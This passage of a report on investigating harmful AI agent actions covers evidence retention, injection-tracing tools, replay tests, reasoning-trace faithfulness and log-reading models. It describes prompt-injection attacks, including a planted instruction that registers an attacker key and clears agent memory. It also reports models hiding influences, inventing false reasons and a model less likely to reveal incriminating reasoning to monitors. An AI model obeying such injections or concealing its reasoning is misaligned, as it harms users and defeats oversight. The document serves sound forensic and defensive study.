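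This order is a proposal that nobody has tested on a set of real investigations, and some software may not follow it. For example, OpenClaw now keeps the context window for up to 14 days but its runtime logs for only one day. An investigator would do better to check the software's settings before deciding what to copy first.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that evidence close to the event often survives only if somebody had arranged to record it, while durable evidence, such as weights and training data, usually stays with the provider. The party first affected by an incident is therefore often the least able to reach the evidence that would explain it.

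The firm in the mail case is better placed, since it may have both the context window and the transcript. But the customers accused in the letters have neither, so they would depend on records from a firm that may itself be to blame.

### What providers keep

A provider receives the text of the context window with each call to its model. If it keeps a copy, investigators have something to compare with the operator's records, and the operator cannot edit it. OpenAI and Anthropic's *API and data retention* give these default periods:

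| Provider | Records | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | Responses stored through its Responses API | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI | Conversations and agents that OpenAI hosts | Until deleted |
| Anthropic | API prompts and outputs, most models | Not kept |
| Anthropic | API prompts and outputs, Claude Fable and Mythos models from version 5 | 30 days |
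| Anthropic | Transcripts of agents that Anthropic hosts | Until deleted |
| Anthropic | Content that its safety systems flag | Up to 2 years |

According to an older Anthropic page, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company instead deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. It may therefore be worth asking Anthropic for records from other models too, provided the request arrives within that time.

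Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores no prompts or responses, although Anthropic may still keep any of their content that its safety systems flag. Those systems might not flag a false accusation in an otherwise routine business letter. If the operator uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's retention rules apply, and the investigator would have to approach Amazon. An operator who runs an open-weight model on a private server leaves no provider records.

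Customers generally have the easiest access to their own data. Enterprise customers can download compliance logs from OpenAI, which keeps them for 30 days and advises customers who need them for longer to copy them continuously. Anthropic offers organisations a similar service, which by default keeps transcripts of sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, on employees' computers for six years. The firm in the mail case might therefore be able to get records from its provider that it had not kept itself.

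The accused customers have no account through which to request the firm's data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard way for providers to disclose evidence to outsiders, so access depends on the provider's cooperation or legal compulsion. OpenAI and Anthropic say they may keep data longer when the law requires it, but they may already have deleted it routinely by the time a legal demand arrives. The customers would also need to know which provider to ask.

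## Tracing and replay: testing which text caused the action

An investigator needs more than the order of events in the records to find out whether the accusing letters depended on the stranger's email. Software can score each passage in the context window for its influence on the output, or trace the agent's tool calls back to the document that diverted it. A more direct test is to rerun the agent without the suspect text and see whether it repeats the accusation.

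Developers mostly test these methods on attacks they staged themselves. A method that always attributes the action to some outside text can do well on such tests, but it would wrongly flag a harmless email whenever the real cause was the operator or the model. Results on incidents without any injection are the best guide to how often a method makes this mistake.

### Scoring each passage

A language model computes each token from the tokens before it, and its attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use these weights to trace an output to passages in the context. Their software works as follows:

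1. It splits the context into passages, typically of 100 words.
2. It picks 40% of the passages at random and feeds them to the model, together with the original instruction and the output under investigation.
3. For each token in a passage, it averages the attention weights between that token and the output, across all the model's layers. The passage's score is the average of its five highest tokens.
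4. It repeats this for 30 random selections, averages each passage's scores and returns the five passages with the highest averages.

The five-token average and the random selections both prevent dilution. Attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, so an average over the whole passage would hide the signal. The weights also sum to 1, so several passages that call for the same output split the attention, and each looks less important than it is. A random selection often leaves some of these passages out.

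In the main tests, the researchers planted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five random places in long documents, which averaged between 10,600 and 18,400 words. Between 96% and 99% of the passages that AttnTrace returned contained planted text, and it found 78% to 85% of all the contaminated passages. It could not have found them all, because it returned only five passages and an instruction that crosses a boundary between passages contaminates two. Each trace took between 19 and 44 seconds.

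*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier tool from largely the same team, was almost as accurate on these documents but took six to eleven minutes. It measures influence by adding and removing text. It divides the context into groups of passages and scores each group by how much it raises the probability of the output when added to various combinations of the other groups. It keeps the highest-scoring groups, halves them and scores again, until each group is a single passage. To find five responsible passages among 200, it starts with eight groups of 25 and needs about six rounds.

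The simplest version of this idea, called leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time and measures the drop in the output's probability. In the same series of tests, only 17% to 34% of the passages it returned were malicious. The context usually held several planted texts that could each produce the wrong answer, so removing one lowered the probability very little.

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for injected instructions instead of measuring how much each piece of text influenced the output. The method splits the material into coherent segments, identifies those that contain injected instructions, and then finds any injected data that goes with them. Jia, Liu and colleagues report accurate results on eight existing attacks and eight designed to evade the method. But when the AttnTrace researchers ran it on long documents, about 1,093 of the 1,173 tokens it marked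 were clean. They suspect that its detector had never been trained on long text. They were testing a rival to their own tool, but poor performance on long text matters for agents, whose context windows are often very long.

Attackers can also split an instruction into pieces. In one test of AttnTrace, four planted segments contained instructions to find two strings, join them and obey the result. AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the contaminated passages when it returned five passages, and 88% to 98% when it returned ten, but more than half of those ten were uncontaminated.

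Providers of closed models do not release attention weights, so the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as a stand-in. When the context contained three copies of the instruction, tracing GPT-5's outputs with Llama identified 92% of the contaminated passages. Removing the five top-scoring passages cut the attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 60% to zero. This drop is better evidence of cause than the scores, because it depends on GPT-5's own behavior.

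AttnTrace and TracLLM treat the instruction as fixed and score only the material supplied with it. To compare the operator's line about bluntness with the stranger's email, an investigator would have to enter the system prompt as one of the passages to be scored. The researchers did not test either tool that way.

Tracing also measures only influence, so a high score does not show that the text's author was an attacker. Google's AI Overviews once suggested putting glue in pizza sauce because its context included a joke from Reddit, a case that Wang and colleagues use to motivate TracLLM. Tracing could find the joke, but its author had not attacked anybody.

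### False blame in passage scores

The main accuracy figures for AttnTrace and TracLLM come from contexts with planted text. AttnTrace returns its top five passages whatever caused the output, so it would return five even if the model had made up the accusation being traced. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *PIShield* that this kind of tracing assumes somebody has already established that malicious text influenced the output. In a dispute over an agent's conduct, the parties usually disagree about whether that happened.

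AttnTrace used clean contexts in one experiment, which passed the three top-scoring passages to DataSentinel, a separate detector of injected instructions. DataSentinel had flagged every clean document when given the whole text. When given only the three passages, it flagged 6% of the clean documents and missed up to 21% of the attacks, depending on the type of attack. This combination could help clear an email that contains no instruction, but not one whose instruction the model read and ignored, because the detector would correctly flag that instruction.

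*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that case. The researchers collected 1,351 records of agents at work and labelled the main cause of one action in each. In 409 of them the agent did what the user wanted, sometimes despite an injected instruction in a tool result. When that happened, the correct label is the user's request, and the injected text is a distraction.

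Leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in only 37% of these 409 harmless cases, compared with about 60% of the unsafe actions in two of the three collections. A method that measured how much each new item raised the action's probability as the agent received it was right more often in the harmless cases (62%) than in the unsafe ones (34%). Leave-one-out may have done poorly in the harmless cases because an agent's own messages often restate the task, so removing the user's request changes little.

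These figures count every kind of error, so they do not show how often a method wrongly attributed the action to the ignored injection. Language models drafted the labels and people reviewed them, so the labels are judgements rather than the results of reruns. Even so, a method that misses the main cause in more than a third of ordinary cases needs other evidence to support it before anyone relies on it to blame a particular email.

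### Following tool calls back to a document

Passage scores explain one output at a time, but an injection may cause several actions. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to GitHub. A planted instruction on the release page makes the agent register an attacker's access key, read the user's email, check the GitHub account and clear its own working memory. The agent does this in between the steps the user wanted. An investigator who notices only the cleared memory also needs to find the key, so that someone can revoke it.

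AgentTracer starts from the suspicious action and works backwards:

1. It searches the logs for the matching tool call and takes the stretch between that call and the user request before it.
2. A language model reads the reasoning recorded before each tool call and extracts the material that the decision relied on, the intended operation and the expected result. The software links these into a graph, for example from the release page to the registration of the key.
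3. It turns the user's request into a set of permitted operations, targets and conditions. A knowledge base supplies the steps that a request leaves unsaid, such as finding and reading a file before sending it. Any tool call that breaks one of these limits counts as drift from the user's intent.
4. From the suspicious action, it follows the drifting links back as far as they go. If they begin at an external document, it blames that document and reports the log line where the document entered. If they begin anywhere else, it does not report an injection.

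For the main test, the researchers hid 300 successful attacks from each of two collections among five months of ordinary logs, with 1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls. AgentTracer identified the line where the malicious text entered in 93.33% of attacks from one collection and 95.00% from the other. On average, 93.56% of the tool calls in the paths it reconstructed belonged to the attack, and it recovered about 90% of the malicious calls.

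On a separate set of 100 attacks, it found the entry point in 94%, compared with 40% to 76% for seven alternatives. The researchers had to rebuild some of the alternatives from published descriptions, which may have put those at a disadvantage.

They also examined 100 logs without any injection, but only to check the labels on individual links. The software marked 38 of the 394 links as drift. On review, 25 of these were real departures from the user's request and 13 were mistakes, so the software wrongly marked 3.5% of the 369 legitimate links. The researchers did not run the backward trace on these logs, so they could not measure how often AgentTracer blames a document when there was no attack.

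AgentTracer could wrongly report an injection in cases like the 25 real departures. Suppose the mail assistant misunderstands an ordinary complaint from a customer and accuses the customer of fraud. The user never authorised an accusation, so the letter counts as drift, and the recorded reasoning would probably cite the complaint. The path would then begin at an external document, and AgentTracer's final rule would report an injection even though the complaint contained no instruction. An investigator should therefore read the document where the path begins and check whether it contains an instruction.

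The method also depends on full records of the model's reasoning, which many providers replace with summaries. When the researchers linked tool calls by time order instead of by the recorded reasoning, accuracy in identifying the entry point fell from 91% to 74%. The method uses the user's request as its standard of proper conduct, so it doesn't account separately for an operator's standing orders. An agent that runs on a timer may have no recent request to compare its actions with.

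The researchers also tried 45 cases in which the planted text reached the agent through its memory. They located the entry point in more than 85% of them, but considered the sample too small to support a general conclusion.

### Running the agent again

Scores and reconstructed paths are indirect evidence of what the agent would have done without the suspect text, but a rerun can test it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that restores everything the agent could see at a chosen step: the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history. The tool then makes one change and lets the agent continue from there many times. It can redraw the agent's decision at random, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch to another model. It reports how often the harmful outcome recurs, with a confidence interval.

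In Shah's example, a support agent receives a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the purchase, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out the earlier decision, so a developer who blamed that step would fix the wrong thing.

Redrawing each step in turn can locate the decision. But if the tool redraws the harmless lookup at the start, the agent also makes every later decision afresh, including the decision to refund, so the lookup appears to matter. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which a redraw still makes a statistically clear difference, and calls it the point of commitment. After that step, the agent issues the refund whichever later step the tool redraws.

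The point of commitment identifies a decision but not the text that caused it. To test whether the planted message caused the decision, the investigator would replace the message and rerun the agent from the moment the message arrived.

Shah checked the method on simulated processes with known causes. In a three-step process where the middle step determined the outcome, the tool correctly identified that step. The paper illustrates the method with a refund injection but reports no error rate on real incidents, with or without an injection, so the case for the method rests more on the logic of the experiment than on its track record.

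### Removal effects in the mail case

For a passage of text, the most useful result of a rerun is its removal effect:

removal effect = rate of the harmful act with the passage present − rate with the passage removed

The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes the same subtraction for any event in an agent's run. It compares the original outcome with the outcome after deleting or neutralising the event and rerunning what follows.

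Some defences make a similar comparison before the agent acts. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites outside material so that it no longer reads like an order, then has the agent propose its next action again. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes the passages that seem to give orders and leaves the user's request unchanged. If the agent no longer proposes the same action, the outside text probably caused it.

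Suppose the firm reruns its mail assistant 20 times in each of three conditions, using a dummy mail server so that no customer receives a letter. The counts in this example are invented.

| Text given to the assistant | Runs with a false accusation |
|---|---|
| Everything | 14 of 20 |
| Everything except the stranger's email | 1 of 20 |
| Everything except the operator's "be blunt" line | 5 of 20 |

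The removal effect is 13 runs in 20 (65 percentage points) for the email and 9 runs in 20 (45 points) for the bluntness line. Both texts made a false accusation more likely, and the firm could have prevented most of the accusations by removing either one.

The effects of removing the email (13) and the line (9) are not shares of the blame, because they add up to 22 runs and there were only 14 accusations to explain. A fourth condition, with both texts removed, can explain the extra 8. Suppose the firm runs it 20 times and gets no accusations. The email alone then accounts for 5 accusations and the line alone for 1, so the remaining 8 of the 14 need both texts. Removing either text eliminates those 8, so they are counted in both effects.

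Shah's tool can divide such a total with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that TracLLM also uses. This method averages each cause's contribution over every possible order of the causes. The email adds 5 accusations if it comes first and 13 if it comes after the line, for an average of 9. The line adds 1 if it comes first and 9 if it comes after the email, for an average of 5. The averages sum to the total of 14.

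In one of Shah's simulations, harm occurred only if two separate steps went wrong, and each step's exact share was 0.455. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and assigned almost no share to an irrelevant third step.

Weighting every order equally is a convention, and it does not account for the stranger having asked for fraud accusations while the firm asked only for bluntness. The shares of 9 and 5 divide up a statistical effect but do not determine who should answer for the harm.

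### Chance and small samples

The assistant may write an accusation in one run and a polite reminder in the next, because models usually choose each token partly at random. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not make a hosted model fully repeatable. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change how the results are rounded. Shah adds that some frontier models may not accept a temperature setting. A model on the investigator's own machine, with a fixed random seed and one request at a time, replayed exactly. For hosted models, the tool reports how often a replay matched the original actions.

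One rerun therefore proves very little, and even 20 leave a lot of uncertainty. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the effect of removing the email is 36 to 81 percentage points, and for removing the bluntness line it is 14 to 66. Both effects are probably real, but these counts aren't enough to conclude that removing the email had the larger effect. If the two removals worked equally well, a gap of four or more runs between them would still appear about one time in ten.

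Rare conduct is even harder to test. If an agent commits a harmful act in one run out of 200, then 20 reruns with the complete context will miss it about 90% of the time. The investigator would then have a baseline rate of zero, which removing text from the context could not lower. This could easily happen in a case like MJ Rathbun's, where the agent attacked only one maintainer. An investigator might need several hundred runs to make a meaningful comparison.

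### Edits that change more than one thing

Removing an email also shortens the context and shifts everything after it, which may affect the output regardless of the email's content. A sensible control is to remove an unrelated email of about the same length instead. If that also cuts the accusations from 14 to 5, the assistant is sensitive to any disturbance, and there is less reason to blame the stranger's email.

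After an edit, a rerun may soon have little in common with the original run. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a small web agent that chose from a list of possible actions on live websites. They deleted the action it had chosen and let it choose again. The two runs diverged so quickly that the researchers considered them incomparable after one step. If the mail assistant opens different messages and writes to different customers in a rerun, it may make no accusation for reasons unrelated to the missing email.

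He and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping the agent's past actions unchanged and changing only the outside text. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it can hide an influence that has already spread. Suppose the assistant read the email and then wrote a note in its plan to accuse late payers. If the investigator removes the email but keeps the plan, the accusation will recur and the email will seem harmless. It is better to restart from just before the assistant opened the email, or to remove the plan as well.

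Reruns also need substitutes for live tools. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools and exclude real ones with side effects, because running them again could, for example, issue more refunds. But if the agent acts differently in a rerun, it may request a page or file that the original log does not contain, and the investigator then has to make up the tool's response.

### Several sufficient causes

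A text that helped cause the action can still have a removal effect near zero. If the assistant had saved the stranger's instruction to memory, either the email or the memory entry might be enough to cause the action. Removing only one of them might then leave the rate at 14 in 20, and the effect would appear only when both were removed. Leave-one-out failed on documents with several planted texts for the same reason.

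Wang and colleagues distinguish outputs that need every member of a set of texts from outputs that need only one of them. They prove that TracLLM will find the responsible texts in both situations if it uses exact Shapley values and returns at least as many passages as there are responsible texts. The proof assumes that the output depends on the texts in one of these two ways. The mail case fits neither, because the email alone produces some accusations and the bluntness line makes them much more frequent. Investigators should therefore remove suspect texts in groups as well as one at a time, and a group should include every copy, summary or paraphrase of the same instruction.

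### Missing text and missing models

These tests require the complete context window. Investigators who reconstruct it from transcripts and files cannot test any passage they leave out. If the harmful act never recurs in the rebuilt context, the reason may be a missing passage, chance or a change in the model.

The provider may also have updated or retired the original model since the incident, and without a verifiable record of the version, the investigator may not know whether the model has changed. Replaying the incident on a different model can be misleading, because models differ greatly in how readily they follow injected text. In the AttnTrace tests, the same attack on the same documents succeeded 86% of the time against Qwen-2-7B, 60% against GPT-5 and 38% against Claude Haiku 3. A firm that used the Qwen model to replay an incident involving Claude Haiku 3 could greatly overestimate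 the effect of the email.

Small open models did well as stand-ins for locating planted text, which is easier than measuring how much removing it changes the agent's action. Investigators can use them to decide where to look, but they have to measure the size of that change on the model that was running at the time.

### Conduct that survives every removal

Suppose the firm removes the email, the bluntness line and every suspicious memory entry, and the assistant still accuses customers of fraud in 12 of 20 runs. None of the removed passages is necessary for the accusation, so the model is more likely to be the cause. How much more likely depends on how well the investigator chose the passages to remove. If the behavior persists after such removals in 90% of incidents that the model caused by itself and 30% of those caused by text that nobody suspected, the likelihood ratio is 3. An investigator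 who began with a 50% probability that the model was responsible would raise it to 75%.

An investigator can never remove all the text that might have caused the action, because a model needs some input to run. The remaining context includes the task, the tool descriptions and perhaps instructions from the provider that the firm cannot see. A template for overdue accounts that mentions "fraudulent non-payment" might prompt the accusations without looking like an instruction. The assistant's earlier messages may also repeat an idea from a passage already removed.

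Swapping the model is another useful test, and Shah's tool includes it. The investigator runs several other models on the remaining text. If they write polite reminders while the original keeps alleging fraud, something about the original model contributes to the allegation. If they all allege fraud, the remaining text is probably prompting it, although models trained on similar data could share the same fault.

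Even a clear difference between models does not show whether the fault came from ordinary training, a recent update or sabotaged data. Methods that trace outputs to the context cannot distinguish these causes, and Wang and colleagues leave the task of tracing outputs to training data to other research.

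## Explanations given by the agent and by AI systems that read its logs

Replay takes many runs and a complete context window. Reading the assistant's reasoning trace, or asking the assistant why it accused customers of fraud, takes much less work. An investigator can also give the whole log to a different language model and ask what happened. These methods usually produce a fluent explanation, whether or not it is true.

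### Influences missing from the trace

To measure how often traces omit a real influence, researchers plant a hint in a question and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
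3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, Young counts the hint as the cause.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the trace and judges whether the reasoning relied on the hint.

Hints in the text changed the model's answer in 10,276 runs, and the model acknowledged the hint in its trace in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to the model's size.

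Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to an answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. A poisoned memory entry resembles the second kind, because the agent reads it as a note from its own past. Traces may therefore be least informative about poisoned memory, which is one of the hardest causes to find.

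These rates depend heavily on how the test is run and graded. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young extended that experiment and found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient or the model had changed. Grading Young's traces a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%.

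Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the stranger's email caused the false accusation, and then finds that the email doesn't appear in the trace. If traces omit 30% of the texts that influenced the output and 90% of those that didn't, the probability that the email was the cause falls to 25%. If they instead omit 60% of influential texts, as Seed-1.6-Flash's did, it falls only to 40%. The email's absence from the trace is therefore weak evidence that it had no effect.

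The messages an agent sends are even less informative than its reasoning traces. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint. In 55.4% of cases the words appeared in the trace but not in the visible answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained any of these words. The search terms included ordinary words such as "source" and "consistent", so some matches may be accidental. Still, an operator who keeps an agent's messages but not its traces probably loses most of this evidence.

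A trace can omit the real reason for an answer if the model settled on that answer before it began to write. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a model's final answer could be predicted from its internal activity before any reasoning appeared. When that activity was altered to push the model towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented false premises to support that answer.

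### Decisions that form during the reasoning

Some decisions do form while the model is writing its trace. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed agents up to the moment they first read a planted instruction, then let each continue several times. They measured how much of the outcome was already fixed at that moment:

share fixed at reading = variance between situations ÷ total variance

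If the agent obeyed 90% of the time in half of the situations and 10% of the time in the other half, the share would be 0.16 ÷ 0.25, or 0.64. If it always obeyed in some situations and never obeyed in the others, the share would be 1.

For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the share was 0.91 without a reasoning step and 0.62 with one. The researchers cut the reasoning short at different points and had the agent continue from there. In the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of what was still undecided, and the first 70% settled 62%. For an agent like this, the reasoning trace can contain evidence about the decision that is not in the context window.

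With reasoning switched on, two runs of the same task differed up to 35% of the time in whether the agent obeyed an instruction. A trace in which the agent quotes and obeys an instruction could therefore be accurate even if the agent ignores that instruction in a rerun.

Traces are most useful when the model needs to write things down to carry out the task. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for the reasoning trace.) METR gave three models maths problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were too complicated for the models to use without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three where the model might have hidden both the clue and the steps it took to work it out.

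METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the traces without seeing the clues. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that had not, a likelihood ratio of about 26. It did almost as well on simple clues that the models often failed to mention, probably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when the trace doesn't show the working.

Reasoning traces would be less informative to an investigator of the false accusation, because an agent can write an ordinary collection letter without elaborate reasoning. It can also follow an instruction to accuse late payers of fraud without mentioning the instruction in its traces. The attack on Shambaugh took research and drafting, so MJ Rathbun's traces would probably be more informative, if the operator still had them.

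A trace is most useful for attribution when it describes the planted text before the agent acts on it. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to collect negative reviews from a website. Its trace described a "policy announcement" that seemed to block the page, and the agent then accepted the fake terms. In another example, GPT-5 clicked on a planted link with no recorded reasoning. The planted text included an instruction to keep narration brief, which may have suppressed the trace.

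If the mail assistant quotes the stranger's instruction in its trace, treats it as company policy and then drafts the accusation, that would be strong evidence that the email contributed, because the assistant would be unlikely to write this if the email had made no difference. If it quotes the instruction and rejects it, that is evidence against the email having contributed. Either account needs checking against the assistant's actions, as Yao and colleagues do by comparing the reasoning with the tool calls that followed. Repeated runs without the email can test it further.

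Newer models' reasoning logs may contain less evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, although OpenAI's concerns about evasion are based largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

### Questioning the agent afterwards

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted text into a model's reasoning trace and later asked the model to explain its answer. They asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. The inserted text told the model to leave him out and gave either a hostile reason ("I hate human") or a plausible one, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name.

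Across 50 such questions, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists before the insertion and in 7% to 44% after it, depending on the model and the reason. The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned the item. The table shows how often it gave the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Hostile reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
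| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Otherwise, the models typically gave unrelated explanations, for example that they had wanted a more diverse range of fields. At least one model that admitted the hostile reason referred to its private "think" section, so it could apparently still see the inserted text.

The table may understate how often DeepSeek-R1 told the truth. The paper describes asking the question only when the item was missing from the list, but its results cover all 30,000 runs. If runs where the item was still on the list were counted as failures to disclose, DeepSeek-R1's corrected disclosure rates could be about 7% for hostile reasons and 63% for plausible ones. Even so, the models repeated a reason much less often when it made them look bad, as the reason for a false accusation may well do.

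*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces a later explanation in a separate computation, which starts from the answer already given. This computation may not use the information that led to the answer, and the model may instead construct a plausible story from the transcript. If the explanation omits a cause, the transcript alone can't show whether the model failed to draw on that cause when explaining or drew on it without naming it.

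An investigator can check how much the agent's explanation adds by giving the same transcript to an unrelated model. If that model gives the same explanation, the agent's version may reflect no special knowledge of its reasons. Anything MJ Rathbun wrote afterwards about its operator or the attack may likewise reflect no special knowledge. The operator also switched between models, so the model that wrote these later accounts may not have written the attack.

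The way an investigator asks may also affect the answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models misjudged which text a teenager had written and were then asked to explain their errors. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. The model that described its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it. The errors were the models' own, so the study doesn't show that models accept blame for other people's actions. But an investigator who begins by telling the assistant that it wrongly accused customers could get a convincing confession that leaves out the stranger's email.

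Questions with testable answers are more useful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to propose a change to the input that would alter their decision, and larger models more often proposed changes that worked. The firm could ask its assistant which text, if removed, would have led it to send a polite reminder, then rerun the assistant without that text. The rerun would test the answer whether or not the assistant had any insight into its own reasons.

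When a model is questioned about its earlier output, its reasoning may reveal more than its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, with the original reasoning still in context. A monitor, a second model that looks for signs of particular behaviour, improved more when it could read the new reasoning than when it saw only the new answer. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. Outside investigators could not easily repeat the method on most closed models, because only the provider can read the full reasoning.

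### Finding the responsible step

An agent's log can be too long for a person to read closely, so investigators may give it to a language model. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* that text in the evidence can mislead an AI system that examines it. But AI systems that read logs also make many mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead them.

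Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains logs of tasks that teams of agents failed to complete. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that each log is labeled with the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure. Step accuracy is the share of logs for which a method identifies that step. Agent accuracy is the share for which it identifies the right agent. Identifying the agent is easier because the same agent may act many times. According to Shah, the best step accuracy of language models in the original tests was only about 14%.

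Specialised methods have since improved on those early results. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to convert each step into numbers, then looks for abrupt changes and for links between steps. It significantly outperformed methods that have a language model judge the log. In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reported that a method that follows how an error spreads had the highest step accuracy of those it compared on both parts of Who&When. Across all the methods in that comparison, step accuracy was still much lower than agent accuracy.

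Some scores also give credit for near misses. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a newer benchmark, reports a second, looser step accuracy that counts an answer as correct if it is within a fixed number of steps of the right one. That may be enough for a developer looking for a bug, but in the mail case, a single step could separate the tool call that opened the stranger's email from the decision to obey it.

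The labels in these benchmarks, like the point of commitment in a replay, identify a step taken by an agent. Neither identifies the prompt or planted email that led to the step, so even perfect step accuracy would not establish what caused the false accusation.

### Correct guesses and supported findings

A log reader can also give the right answer without the evidence for it. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* with 64 cases from simulated banking runs. The agents had to state which inputs each action was based on, using short labels such as "in-3". A separate table linked each label to a record in the log.

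In one case, an agent read a bill that contained an account number, then sent money to that account and cited "in-3". The tool log alone shows that the number appeared in the bill before the transfer, but not that "in-3" refers to the bill. A reader without the table cannot tell from the records whether it does, though the bill is the obvious candidate.

Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, read each case with and without the table. In 28 of the 64 cases, a reader needed the table to identify the cited record. These were the results for those 28:

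| Reader | Table | Correctly declined to answer | Supported findings | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Withheld | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | Withheld | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Without the table, 85% of Sonnet's unsupported claims were right, compared with 57% of Luna's. Someone with only the readers' reports and the incomplete records could not have told which claims were right, but anyone with the table could have checked by looking up the label.

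An ordinary accuracy score would not have shown most of this improvement. Across all 64 cases, the table increased the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full records from 46 to only 49. Many of its answers stayed the same but were now supported by evidence.

Without the table, the two readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases, so agreement between them could not safely replace the table. Replacing labels such as "in-3" with random strings reduced Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26.

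The readers made mistakes even when they had the table. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels answered every question correctly or declined when it should have. An investigator would do better to use the program for questions this mechanical. The study covers only 13 banking tasks. It also doesn't show how often real logs lack such links, because the researchers removed the table themselves.

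Suppose the mail assistant's notes cite "message 12" as the basis for the accusation. If the firm exports the log without the list of message numbers, a model may report that message 12 is the stranger's email. It may well be right, but others need the list to verify this, so the firm should supply it. Even then, the list and notes would show only that the assistant cited the email, which is still just the assistant's own account of why it wrote the letter.

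## What investigators with internal records have concluded

Several companies have published investigations of harmful behavior by their own AI systems. These investigators had access to prompts and logs, and sometimes the model, whereas Shambaugh never saw MJ Rathbun's private messages. xAI blamed a change to a system prompt, researchers traced an attack on the Cline coding tool to planted text, and Anthropic and OpenAI examined their own models' behavior.

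### A changed prompt at xAI

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. The next evening, in a statement that Gizmodo quotes, xAI announced that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI also admitted that the change had bypassed its review process and said the company had reversed it.

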